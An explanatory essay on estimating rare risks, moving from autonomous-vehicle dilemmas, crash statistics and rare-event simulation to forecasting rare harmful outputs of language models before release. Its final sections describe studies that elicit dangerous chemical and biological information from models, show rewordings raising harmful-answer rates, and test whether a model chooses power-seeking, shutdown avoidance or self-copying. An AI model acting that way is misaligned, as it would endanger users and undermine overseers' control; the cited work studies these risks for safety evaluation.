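Driving software, like a car's physical design, can shift risk from some people to others. A car that keeps further from trucks may pass closer to cyclists. A car that follows the one ahead more closely gets its passengers there sooner, at some risk to the people in front. These choices change the risk on a single trip too little for anyone to notice, but the software makes them on every trip.

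Suppose a fleet makes a billion trips a year, and its designers are considering a lane position slightly further from oncoming traffic and closer to cyclists. On an average trip, the change lowers the chance that a passenger dies by 15 in a billion and raises the chance that a cyclist dies by 10 in a billion.

passengers: 15 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 trips = 15 fewer deaths a year

cyclists: 10 ÷ 1,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 trips = 10 more deaths a year

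Changing the lane position lowers the yearly risk of death by less than one in 100,000 for a passenger who takes 500 trips a year. A pilot project of a million trips would almost certainly record no deaths from either cause. Yet the designers' choice determines whether 15 passengers or 10 cyclists die each year, and the right choice depends on one's moral view. Designers who count only deaths will make the change, because it saves five lives a year. They will refuse if they think that imposing a death on a cyclist is more than 1.5 times as bad as failing to prevent a passenger's death. The weight of at least five in Keeling's motorcyclist case would rule out the change if it applied to risks this small.

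Braking does not settle how a car should distribute risk, because a moving car always has some position in its lane. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) calls this a continuous trolley problem and argues that heuristics such as "hitting the brakes" cannot avoid it. A car's software will distribute risk even if the company declines to think about how.

*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two programs cause the same number of deaths but distribute them differently. Conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Program A would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and Program B would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs prevent 80 of the 100 deaths, but under Program B nearly all the benefit goes to the people inside the cars. A company that reported only an 80% cut in deaths could be using either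 program. Customers would have reason to prefer Program B, so a company could not count on the market to protect cyclists.

Comparing how cars divide deaths between passengers and pedestrians requires the totals as well as the ratio. Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one car with a ratio of passenger to pedestrian deaths of 1 to 2 and another with a ratio of 1 to 7, and ask whether society would accept the discrepancy. If the first car killed 10 passengers and 20 pedestrians, and the second killed 2 passengers and 14 pedestrians over the same distance, the second would be safer for both groups despite its worse-looking ratio, and banning it would lead to more deaths in both.

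The bull bar reply shows that designers face a moral question in ordinary driving, but it gives much less support for using the trolley case itself. Awad and colleagues concede that people's answers to the dilemma do not solve the statistical problem, and defend those answers only as a starting point for studying it. Bonnefon and colleagues add that the simple version lets the public see a trade-off that would otherwise stay hidden in software. That is a good reason to use it to explain the issue, but an engineer could accept the whole bull bar argument and still refuse to discuss Goodall's tunnel.

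Himmelreich takes roughly that position. He would rather discuss how a car should approach a crosswalk it cannot see clearly. A human driver decides this by feel, and one person's habits make little difference overall, but a car company has to decide it for all its cars at every crosswalk. Slowing down more makes pedestrians safer but delays traffic.

Money can influence the decision too. American courts base damages for a death partly on the income the victim's dependants have lost, so a company trying to keep its liability constant has an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. Imitating human drivers would not remove the problem. Himmelreich cites research suggesting that drivers' willingness to yield to pedestrians varies with age, race and income, and a car trained on their behaviour could learn the same bias without anyone having written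 it down. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* also urges ethicists to turn from sacrificial dilemmas to everyday judgement, particularly for end-to-end systems, whose training centres on copying how people drive. (Phronesis is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.)

### Software that weighs the risks

Designers can also put the trade-off into the software explicitly, where others can inspect it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a planner that works in four steps:

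1. The software generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each path imposes on each road user.
2. It sorts the paths by validity. One that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is available only if there is nothing better, so the car will not make a dangerous pass when it could stay behind a cyclist.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost for risk, lost time and discomfort. If no path is valid, only risk counts.
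4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and then starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software estimates harm from the speeds, the masses, and the angle and point of impact, using a formula that was fitted to American crash records and ignores age and sex. Mass matters a great deal because when a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes fifteen times as much as the car's.

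The cost for risk combines four principles. The first favours the lowest average risk, and the second favours equal risks. The third, maximin, minimises the worst injury that could happen, however unlikely. The fourth gives less weight, but never zero, to risks borne by people who are responsible for them, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

The principles can conflict, as in this example with invented numbers. A car can pass a cyclist closely, or pass wide and come nearer to oncoming traffic. Risks are in millionths, and the worst possible injury is the same either way.

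| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |

Passing close has the lower average, but passing wide is more equal. If the designers weight the two principles equally and leave responsibility aside, passing close scores 7 and passing wide scores 4.5, so the car chooses the lower score and passes wide. It will pass close only if they weight the average more than six times as heavily as equality. The designers' view of how much each principle matters sets the weights in the program, so a different view can change how the car passes.

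Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, weighting the principles equally. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Across the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed pedestrians and cyclists to considerably less. The simulated crashes mostly fitted this pattern, but there were few of them, and the total harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test because the simulated traffic did not react to the car. They also do not say what the weights should be, because they think society should decide.

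In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that this planner estimates every risk from the automated car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have calculated that it has room to pull in, but the other driver does not know what the car will do and so faces more uncertainty. The researchers' own planner can minimise the car's risk as the car estimates it (egoistic), the risk as it would appear to other road users (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective).

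They ran 683 scenarios seven times each, covering the three settings and different levels of uncertainty among the other drivers. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk score by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the score for each of the others by 8.4% to 22.3%. The purely altruistic setting had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car. The setting also changed how the car drove. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped and let it pass.

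These scores are the planner's own estimates, not counts of injuries. The other vehicles followed fixed paths, and the researchers chose by hand how uncertain their drivers would be, so the percentages may not hold on real roads. But engineers can directly test a claim that the moral question makes no difference to the design by running the same scenarios under each moral view and comparing where the car goes. In Davnall's single-vehicle dilemma, the car should usually brake in a straight line under every view. At that T-junction, it would turn under one view and wait under another.

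## Estimating how often a case occurs from operating records

Different moral views sometimes lead to different designs, as they did at the T-junction. Even then, an engineer may argue that a case is too rare to design for, as Chatham did when he cited millions of automated miles without such a case. A record like that puts an upper bound on how often the case occurs, and the bound is easy to calculate.

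### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a case has probability p of coming up in any one mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through a mile without it is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n miles without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. By the usual convention, a statistician rules out any p that would have given the clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest p that survives is the one for which

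(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n miles with no cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate could be anywhere below that limit, including zero.

Chatham's record was short. According to Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), Google's self-driving fleet, which later became Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. If no case occurred in that distance, the rule of three (three divided by the number of miles) gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.3 cases per million miles. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that rate would mean some 20,000 cases a day nationwide. That number is implausibly high, but the fleet's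 record alone could not rule it out.

The record is now much longer. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It does not publish a count of dilemmas, but suppose its cars never met a case like Goodall's tunnel in all that driving:

3 ÷ 271,300,000 ≈ 1.1 per 100 million miles

1.1 per 100 million × 3.2 trillion miles ≈ 35,000 cases a year

This limit is hardly tighter than one based on the national death toll. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, give the US fatality rate for 2023 as 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 40,000 deaths a year. A case that always kills somebody cannot happen more often than that.

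Suppose instead that the rate is as low as Freewheeling's illustrative figure of one trolley case per 12 billion miles. Waymo's cars would have had about a 2% chance of meeting even one, but American drivers would still meet around 270 a year. Showing that the rate is no higher than this would take 36 billion miles without a case. American drivers cover that distance in about four days, but nobody examines their trips for dilemmas.

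If the record contains one case, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and if it contains three, about 7.8. The limit also depends on how reliably reviewers recognise cases, and Chatham did not say how anyone had looked for them. If the people reviewing Waymo's driving would recognise only one dilemma in ten, the fleet has in effect driven 27 million miles for this purpose, and the limit rises tenfold to 350,000 cases a year.

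The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same from mile to mile. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system safety mailing list. He argues that each software update, perhaps weekly, and each change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and only the current week's software counts, the limit is 75 per 100 million miles. That seems too strict for this purpose, because an update can change how a car responds to a child running out from behind a rock, and how fast the car is going at the time, but not how often children run out. Location is a more serious problem. Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas, and Atlanta accounts for only 8.6 million of them, so the limit for Atlanta alone is about 31 times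 as high as the limit for the whole fleet.

Operating experience hardly helps to establish very small probabilities. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* gives the example of commercial aviation, where a manufacturer may want to claim that the chance of an accident is less than one in a billion per hour. The flying done before certification adds almost nothing to the manufacturer's existing confidence. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion accident-free hours to support that claim from the record alone, or one aircraft flying continuously for about 340,000 years. A company that says a case occurs less than once in a billion hours must be relying on an argument about the design, and should present that argument instead of its record.

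### Waymo's crash rates

Crashes are much easier to count than dilemmas. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the places where it operates, and reports these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

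Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent than in the benchmark, and crashes that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent. The counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human crash rates come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, covering only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Crash rates vary a lot within a city, so the analysts give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to police. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities, but without the correction Waymo's injury rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate.

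The analysis has other limits. The mileage data are annual averages, so the analysts cannot adjust for time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. The company does the analysis itself, though it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and the data are public. It gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

The reduction varies by type of crash. It is smallest, at 48%, for injuries in front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, which make up about half of the injury crashes Waymo's cars still have. A crash with Davnall's truck, which follows too closely, would belong in this category. But the category also includes crashes in which the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead, so the figure doesn't measure the danger of braking hard.

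These figures support Chatham's view that engineers should concentrate on avoiding bad situations. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about three. A trolley case in the strict sense ends with someone badly hurt whatever the car does, so nearly all of Waymo's trolley cases should be among those three crashes. Even if all three were trolley cases, the upper limit would be 2.9 per 100 million miles. Somebody could read all three police reports, and if none of the crashes involved a choice between victims, the earlier limit of 1.1 would no longer depend on an assumption.

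The comparison still leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a Waymo swerved to avoid a pedestrian and caused two other cars to collide, that crash would not count.

### What crash reports leave out

No published study appears to have used crash records to count how often a driver had to choose between victims, and the records aren't designed for that. Official databases cover millions of crashes, but Li and colleagues describe them as coarse and lacking context, with little beyond basic facts such as time and place. Studies that fit sensors to ordinary people's cars record the last seconds before a crash in detail but capture few serious crashes. One of the largest, SHRP 2, recorded between 1,000 and 2,000 crashes, most of them minor, over millions of miles.

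To code a crash as a dilemma, a researcher would need to establish that a collision had become unavoidable, that the driver could physically have taken at least two actions, and that those actions would have harmed different people. Checking the second condition alone requires knowing the car's speed, its distance from each person and the grip of the road. In the earlier 40-mile-an-hour example, the driver had a choice only if the pedestrian was between 13 and 20 metres away when the car began to respond. A police officer who arrives ten minutes later usually cannot tell whether the distance was 12 metres or 14. Near misses are even harder to count, because a dilemma that ends with the pedestrian jumping clear leaves no report.

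At least one kind of dilemma is nevertheless familiar to the people who face it. *Endangering yourself to save another* (2019) concerns drivers of heavy vehicles who see a much lighter car coming at them head-on. Often only swerving towards the roadside could save the people in the car, but running off the road may roll the truck over and kill its driver. The driver has to choose who bears the risk in an ordinary type of collision. If the truck rolls over, the official record may make the event look like a single-vehicle accident.

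Automated cars could supply the missing information because they log the position and speed of everything their sensors detect. Engineers could replay each serious crash and near miss with the other manoeuvres the car could have made, and see who would have been hit. Waymo says it captures every crash with its full set of sensors, so a lack of data is probably not what prevents a count.

### Kalra and Paddock's billions of miles

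Before any of this driving had happened, Kalra and Paddock, writing for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95% confidence. They used the 2013 rates for human drivers as a benchmark: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
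| The rate is no higher than for humans, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for humans, if it really is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three in reverse, dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

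*With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) acknowledged that this conclusion depended heavily on the size of the fleet. With 10,000 cars, the 12 years would shrink to six weeks. This is roughly what has happened, except that the cars have been carrying paying passengers instead of testing. Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed every figure in the table for injuries and crashes. They fall just short of the lowest figure for deaths, which the fleet presumably passed in July 2026, since it drives millions of miles a week. But that figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and the mileage is still about 2% of 11 billion.

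The 11 billion miles is also too high a target for a car that is much safer than a human driver, because large differences take fewer miles to detect. If Waymo's true fatality rate were 80% below the 2013 human rate, detecting the difference would take about 580 million miles, based on an exact calculation for small counts. The human rate is also uncertain. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.26 by 2023, and all three rates include freeway driving.

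All of Kalra and Paddock's figures concern totals, such as deaths from every cause. A specific dilemma is only a small part of any total, so measuring its frequency takes far more driving. Researchers can establish from 270 million miles of driving that a car injures fewer people than a human driver would, and still know almost nothing about how often the car will encounter Goodall's tunnel case.

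### Many rare cases add up

Engineers usually dismiss edge cases one at a time, arguing that each almost never happens. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows the problem with this in two examples. In both, a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles.

In the first example there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The testers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles:

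100,000 kinds × 1 per 100 billion miles = 1 per million miles

A billion miles is 1% of 100 billion, so the testers see only about 1% of the kinds of surprise, most of them once. After they fix those 1,000 or so, 99,000 remain, and the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million, which is almost no improvement. Koopman calls this a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of all surprises comes from kinds that are individually very rare.

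Each of the 100,000 kinds is rarer than the trolley case in Freewheeling's illustration, and an engineer could reasonably say of any one of them that it will practically never happen. If the company accepts that argument every time, it will have dismissed the entire risk. A negligibility threshold has the same defect if the company applies it to each kind separately, since anyone can get a case under the threshold by dividing it into narrower kinds. For example, "a child runs out from behind a rock near a tunnel" is rarer than "a child runs out from behind something", and the broader description fits how the crash in Santa Monica began.

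Koopman's numbers are invented, and the slide that introduces the heavy tail has a question mark after the term. A fleet operator can check whether real driving is more like the first example or the second, using a method Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during the Second World War. Dividing the number of kinds of case seen exactly once by the distance driven gives an estimate of how often kinds not yet seen will occur. In Koopman's second example, the testers would have seen about 990 kinds exactly once in a billion miles, so they should expect a new kind about once every million miles. In the first example, they would have seen almost no kinds exactly once. A company that wants to dismiss rare cases could publish this estimate, though critics would want to see how it had divided the cases into kinds.

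In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that many surprises are new combinations of familiar things. A self-driving car should stop and then go when a pedestrian who may want to cross is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but if someone is holding a stop sign on a loose pole, that person is probably a construction worker and the car should wait until the sign turns. A training set could contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs without any examples that show this difference. Koopman also complains that companies use "edge case" as an excuse when an embarrassing video appears, as though rare events didn't threaten safety.

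Larger fleets also encounter more unusual situations. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects new quirks to become problems every time a fleet grows tenfold. A company with 10 cars can be content if they don't hit anything, but with 100 it starts to encounter towed vehicles, wet concrete and utility poles in the middle of the street.

The best reply to concerns about a heavy tail of rare surprises is a reliable measure of total harm. Every kind of surprise that injures someone adds to the injury rate, whether or not anyone has identified it, so a record of about three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles limits the estimate of their combined harm. This is stronger evidence for the company than any number of arguments dismissing individual cases. It applies only to conditions like those in which the cars have driven, and it is weak evidence about surprises where only luck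 has prevented injury so far.

The heavy tail also gives little reason to write a special rule for trolley cases. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, writing a rule for each is hopeless, and most will have nothing to do with choosing between victims. It is more useful to have a response that covers many kinds at once, such as slowing down when the car cannot identify what its sensors detect.

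### Simulating the rare cases

Since waiting for rare events takes a long time, engineers try to produce them in simulation. The simplest way is to imitate ordinary traffic and count the crashes, but this spends nearly all of the computing on runs without a crash. If a crash has probability p per run, estimating p with a relative error of ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) runs. For a crash that happens once in a million runs, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs.

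Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the same problem affects training. A neural network learns by averaging, over many examples, the small changes that would improve its performance. If only one example in a million bears on safety, the other 999,999 add only noise to that average. Under a simplifying assumption, which they think is plausible early in training, the variance of the average is at least a million times what it would be if the noise from the ordinary examples were removed. They call this the curse of rarity. Roff's objection about training episodes also stems from rarity. At Freewheeling's rate, collecting a thousand trolley cases would take a year of the whole world's driving.

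Liu and Feng say the network must be trained on near misses in which the car responded correctly, as well as on crashes.

For testing, the standard remedy is importance sampling. The simulator produces dangerous situations much more often than real traffic does, and the analyst then corrects for the exaggeration. The correction is a likelihood ratio:

weight = probability of the situation in ordinary traffic ÷ probability of the situation in the simulator

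Suppose an oncoming truck drifts into the car's lane on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 2% of those cases. The true crash rate from this cause is 2 per million trips. An engineer who imitated ordinary traffic would need 50 million simulated trips to see 100 crashes. Instead, the engineer makes the truck drift in half of all runs. In 10,000 runs there are 5,000 drifting trucks and about 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

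100 × 0.0002 ÷ 10,000 = 2 per million trips

The answer is the same for a five-thousandth of the work.

Real traffic has too many variables for an engineer to choose the exaggeration by hand. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that finds it automatically. The program simulates a batch of highway scenes, selects the most dangerous ones by how close in time the car came to a collision, adjusts the simulator to produce more scenes like those, and repeats. On a model of a multi-lane highway, it produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. It also ranks the dangerous scenes by how likely they are in ordinary traffic, so engineers can decide which to fix first.

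The speed-up is much smaller than in the truck example because the problem is harder. Liu and Feng warn that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most such tests can handle only short stretches of driving with a few other road users. A trolley case needs at least two potential victims and a reason why the car cannot stop, so it is probably one of the harder scenes to simulate.

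A more basic difficulty is that the top half of the likelihood ratio, the probability of an event in ordinary traffic, must itself be estimated. O'Kelly and colleagues did this by training models to imitate the drivers in US government highway data. In the truck example, the estimate depends on the figure of one drifting truck per 10,000 trips. If the real figure is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulations will make it more precise without correcting the error.

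Combinations of conditions make this worse because, as Li and colleagues point out, simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently. Suppose a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility each affect one trip in 100. If they are independent, all three coincide once in a million trips, but if the same storms cause all of them, they could coincide on nearly one trip in 100. Koopman also notes that simulation tests only situations somebody has thought of.

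Simulation is therefore much better at showing how a car behaves in a dilemma than how often the dilemma occurs. An engineer who builds Goodall's tunnel in a simulator can find out how often the car brakes in time at various speeds, and can rerun the same scene with a swerve to see who gets hurt. But the engineer has to get the number of children who run out near tunnels from observation, and a simulation that takes that number as an input cannot settle a dispute about it.

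## Estimating rare failures of language models before release

A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, runs into rare situations much faster than a fleet of cars does. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and after release users may send it billions a day. Suppose it gives dangerous instructions in reply to one query in a million. At a billion queries a day,

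1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 failures a day

A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a million queries. If the test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures per 1,000 queries, which would allow 3 million failures a day at a billion queries a day. A lack of failures in testing is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for a car.

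Unlike car engineers, developers can repeat exactly the same situation thousands of times. This is useful because models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request on one try and answer it harmfully on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, repeating each request 10,000 times per model. When the models always picked the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they chose words partly at random, Llama gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%.

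### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's output shows the behaviour in question.
2. Rank the queries by p and keep the ten highest. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest p, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
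3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p).
4. Plot the ten scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that reach them, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The score is useful because any score, however high, converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, whereas a line through the raw probabilities would eventually pass 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls along a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues argue informally that elicitation scores should follow this pattern, but the forecasts' accuracy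 is better evidence.

Here is an example with invented numbers, natural logarithms and, for simplicity, a line through two points instead of ten:

| Share of queries that reach this level | p | −log p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.01% | 9.21 | −2.22 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | 5.18 | −1.64 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 3.89 | −1.36 |

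The score rises by 0.29 each time the share falls tenfold. The worst of the 1,000 test queries produces the behaviour once in 1,000 tries, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about once in 50. A developer who saw only the test result might well call it negligible.

### What the forecasts measure

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one failure occurs when the model answers each of the n queries once:

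aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

These measures can differ enormously. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the worst-query risk is one in a million and no query comes near the 50% threshold, yet the aggregate risk is 63%. If instead a single query fails 90% of the time and the rest never do, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 90%. A developer can fix the second model by finding the one bad query, but this won't work for the first, because its risk is spread evenly across all the queries.

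Aggregate risk suits failures that must not happen even once. It is less useful for smaller harms, because it is close to 100% whether the developer should expect ten failures or ten thousand. For smaller harms, the developer can add up the elicitation probabilities to get the expected number of failures.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, the researchers tested whether Claude models would give out information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, made forecasts from a small sample, and compared them with the results from a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were.

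For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, which amounts to assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution. Ordinary queries mostly determine the shape of that curve, although the risk comes from the extreme ones. The researchers report average errors on a logarithmic scale, which convert into these factors:

| Quantity | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal curve |
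|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

The straight line is clearly better, but its average error factor of 47 is large for a method that is usually within a factor of ten. A minority of its forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The absolute errors in worst-query risk averaged only under two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny.

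The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The straight line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal curve did so 72% of the time. A developer can reasonably dismiss a failure based on such a forecast if they would make the same decision with a risk a hundred times higher. If a tenfold error would change the decision, the forecast is not accurate enough.

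A second set of experiments involved no malicious users. The researchers wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the log-normal curve. When no prompt in the test sample had made the bad choice the likelier one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points. (Whether a multiple-choice answer predicts what a model would do in real use is a separate question.)

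### Where the forecasts can go wrong

When the line is fitted to only ten points, one unusual query can shift it. In the invented example, raising the top query's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 2% to 6%. The effect would be smaller with ten points, but it would not disappear. Averaging behaviour-frequency forecasts over many test samples roughly halved the error, but a developer with one small sample can't do that.

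Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, which is far fewer queries than a popular chatbot receives. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and a trend that is linear over the first thousandfold increase may not stay linear after that.

Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence to save computing. A model can reveal the same information in many other sentences, so the true risk is higher. The researchers therefore sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku in a smaller experiment. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query produced the behaviour more than half the time but a query in the larger set did.

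Perhaps the most important assumption is that test and real queries come from the same distribution. People trying to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses, and other users find new uses for it. Even small differences in wording can matter. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, one rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's chance of a harmful answer from 0.02% to 45%. That was the worst of 25 versions, but a chatbot with a billion users will receive far more than 25 versions of any common request.

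To make the test resemble real use, OpenAI's researchers replay earlier conversations with users and have the new model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They tested this method on GPT-5.4, using types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. But replaying conversations doesn't solve the problem of scale. If a developer replayed 100,000 conversations and found no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 30,000 per billion.

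### Probabilities too small to sample

Jones and colleagues built on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which studied a simpler version of the problem. Wu and Hilton fed three very small models different types of random token strings (tokens are words or pieces of words) and tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular token next. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4 billion random inputs of each type, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

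One group of methods searched for inputs that produce the token and used importance sampling, as in the drifting-truck example, to correct for the search. The other group recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from that, without finding an input that produced the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the second approach because searching sometimes fails completely. Their example is SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives that string a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, which is tiny but not zero. Likewise, a developer who searches hard for a failure without finding it has not shown that the failure is impossible.

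Single tokens and random inputs are very unlike a conversation. Jones and colleagues tested more realistic queries and behaviours, but their estimates depend on the straight-line extrapolation being accurate. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling on complete answers, altering a model's internal activity to make it less safe and sampling from the altered version. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas ordinary sampling would find no harmful answers 95% of the time. The method requires access to the model's internals, and any mistakes by the AI judge that labels answers as harmful carry over into the estimate.

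Developers also have to decide whether they would rather overestimate or underestimate the chance of a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares a new estimator with an older one of Wu and Hilton's that tends to overestimate. The new one usually did better when the scoring penalised errors in both directions about equally, but the older one could win when underestimates were penalised much more heavily. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might sensibly choose the older estimator and accept some false alarms.

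### Finding a realistic example

To fix a rare failure, developers need examples of it as well as its probability. They can get examples by pushing a model to misbehave, but these may not resemble what the model would do without being pushed. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference. The researchers had a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, write 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from real users, a billion in all. A program then searched the responses for seven simple behaviours, such as swearing or including a Chinese character. This produced naturally occurring examples of behaviours as rare as one response in 100,000, which the researchers compared with examples from methods that need less computation.

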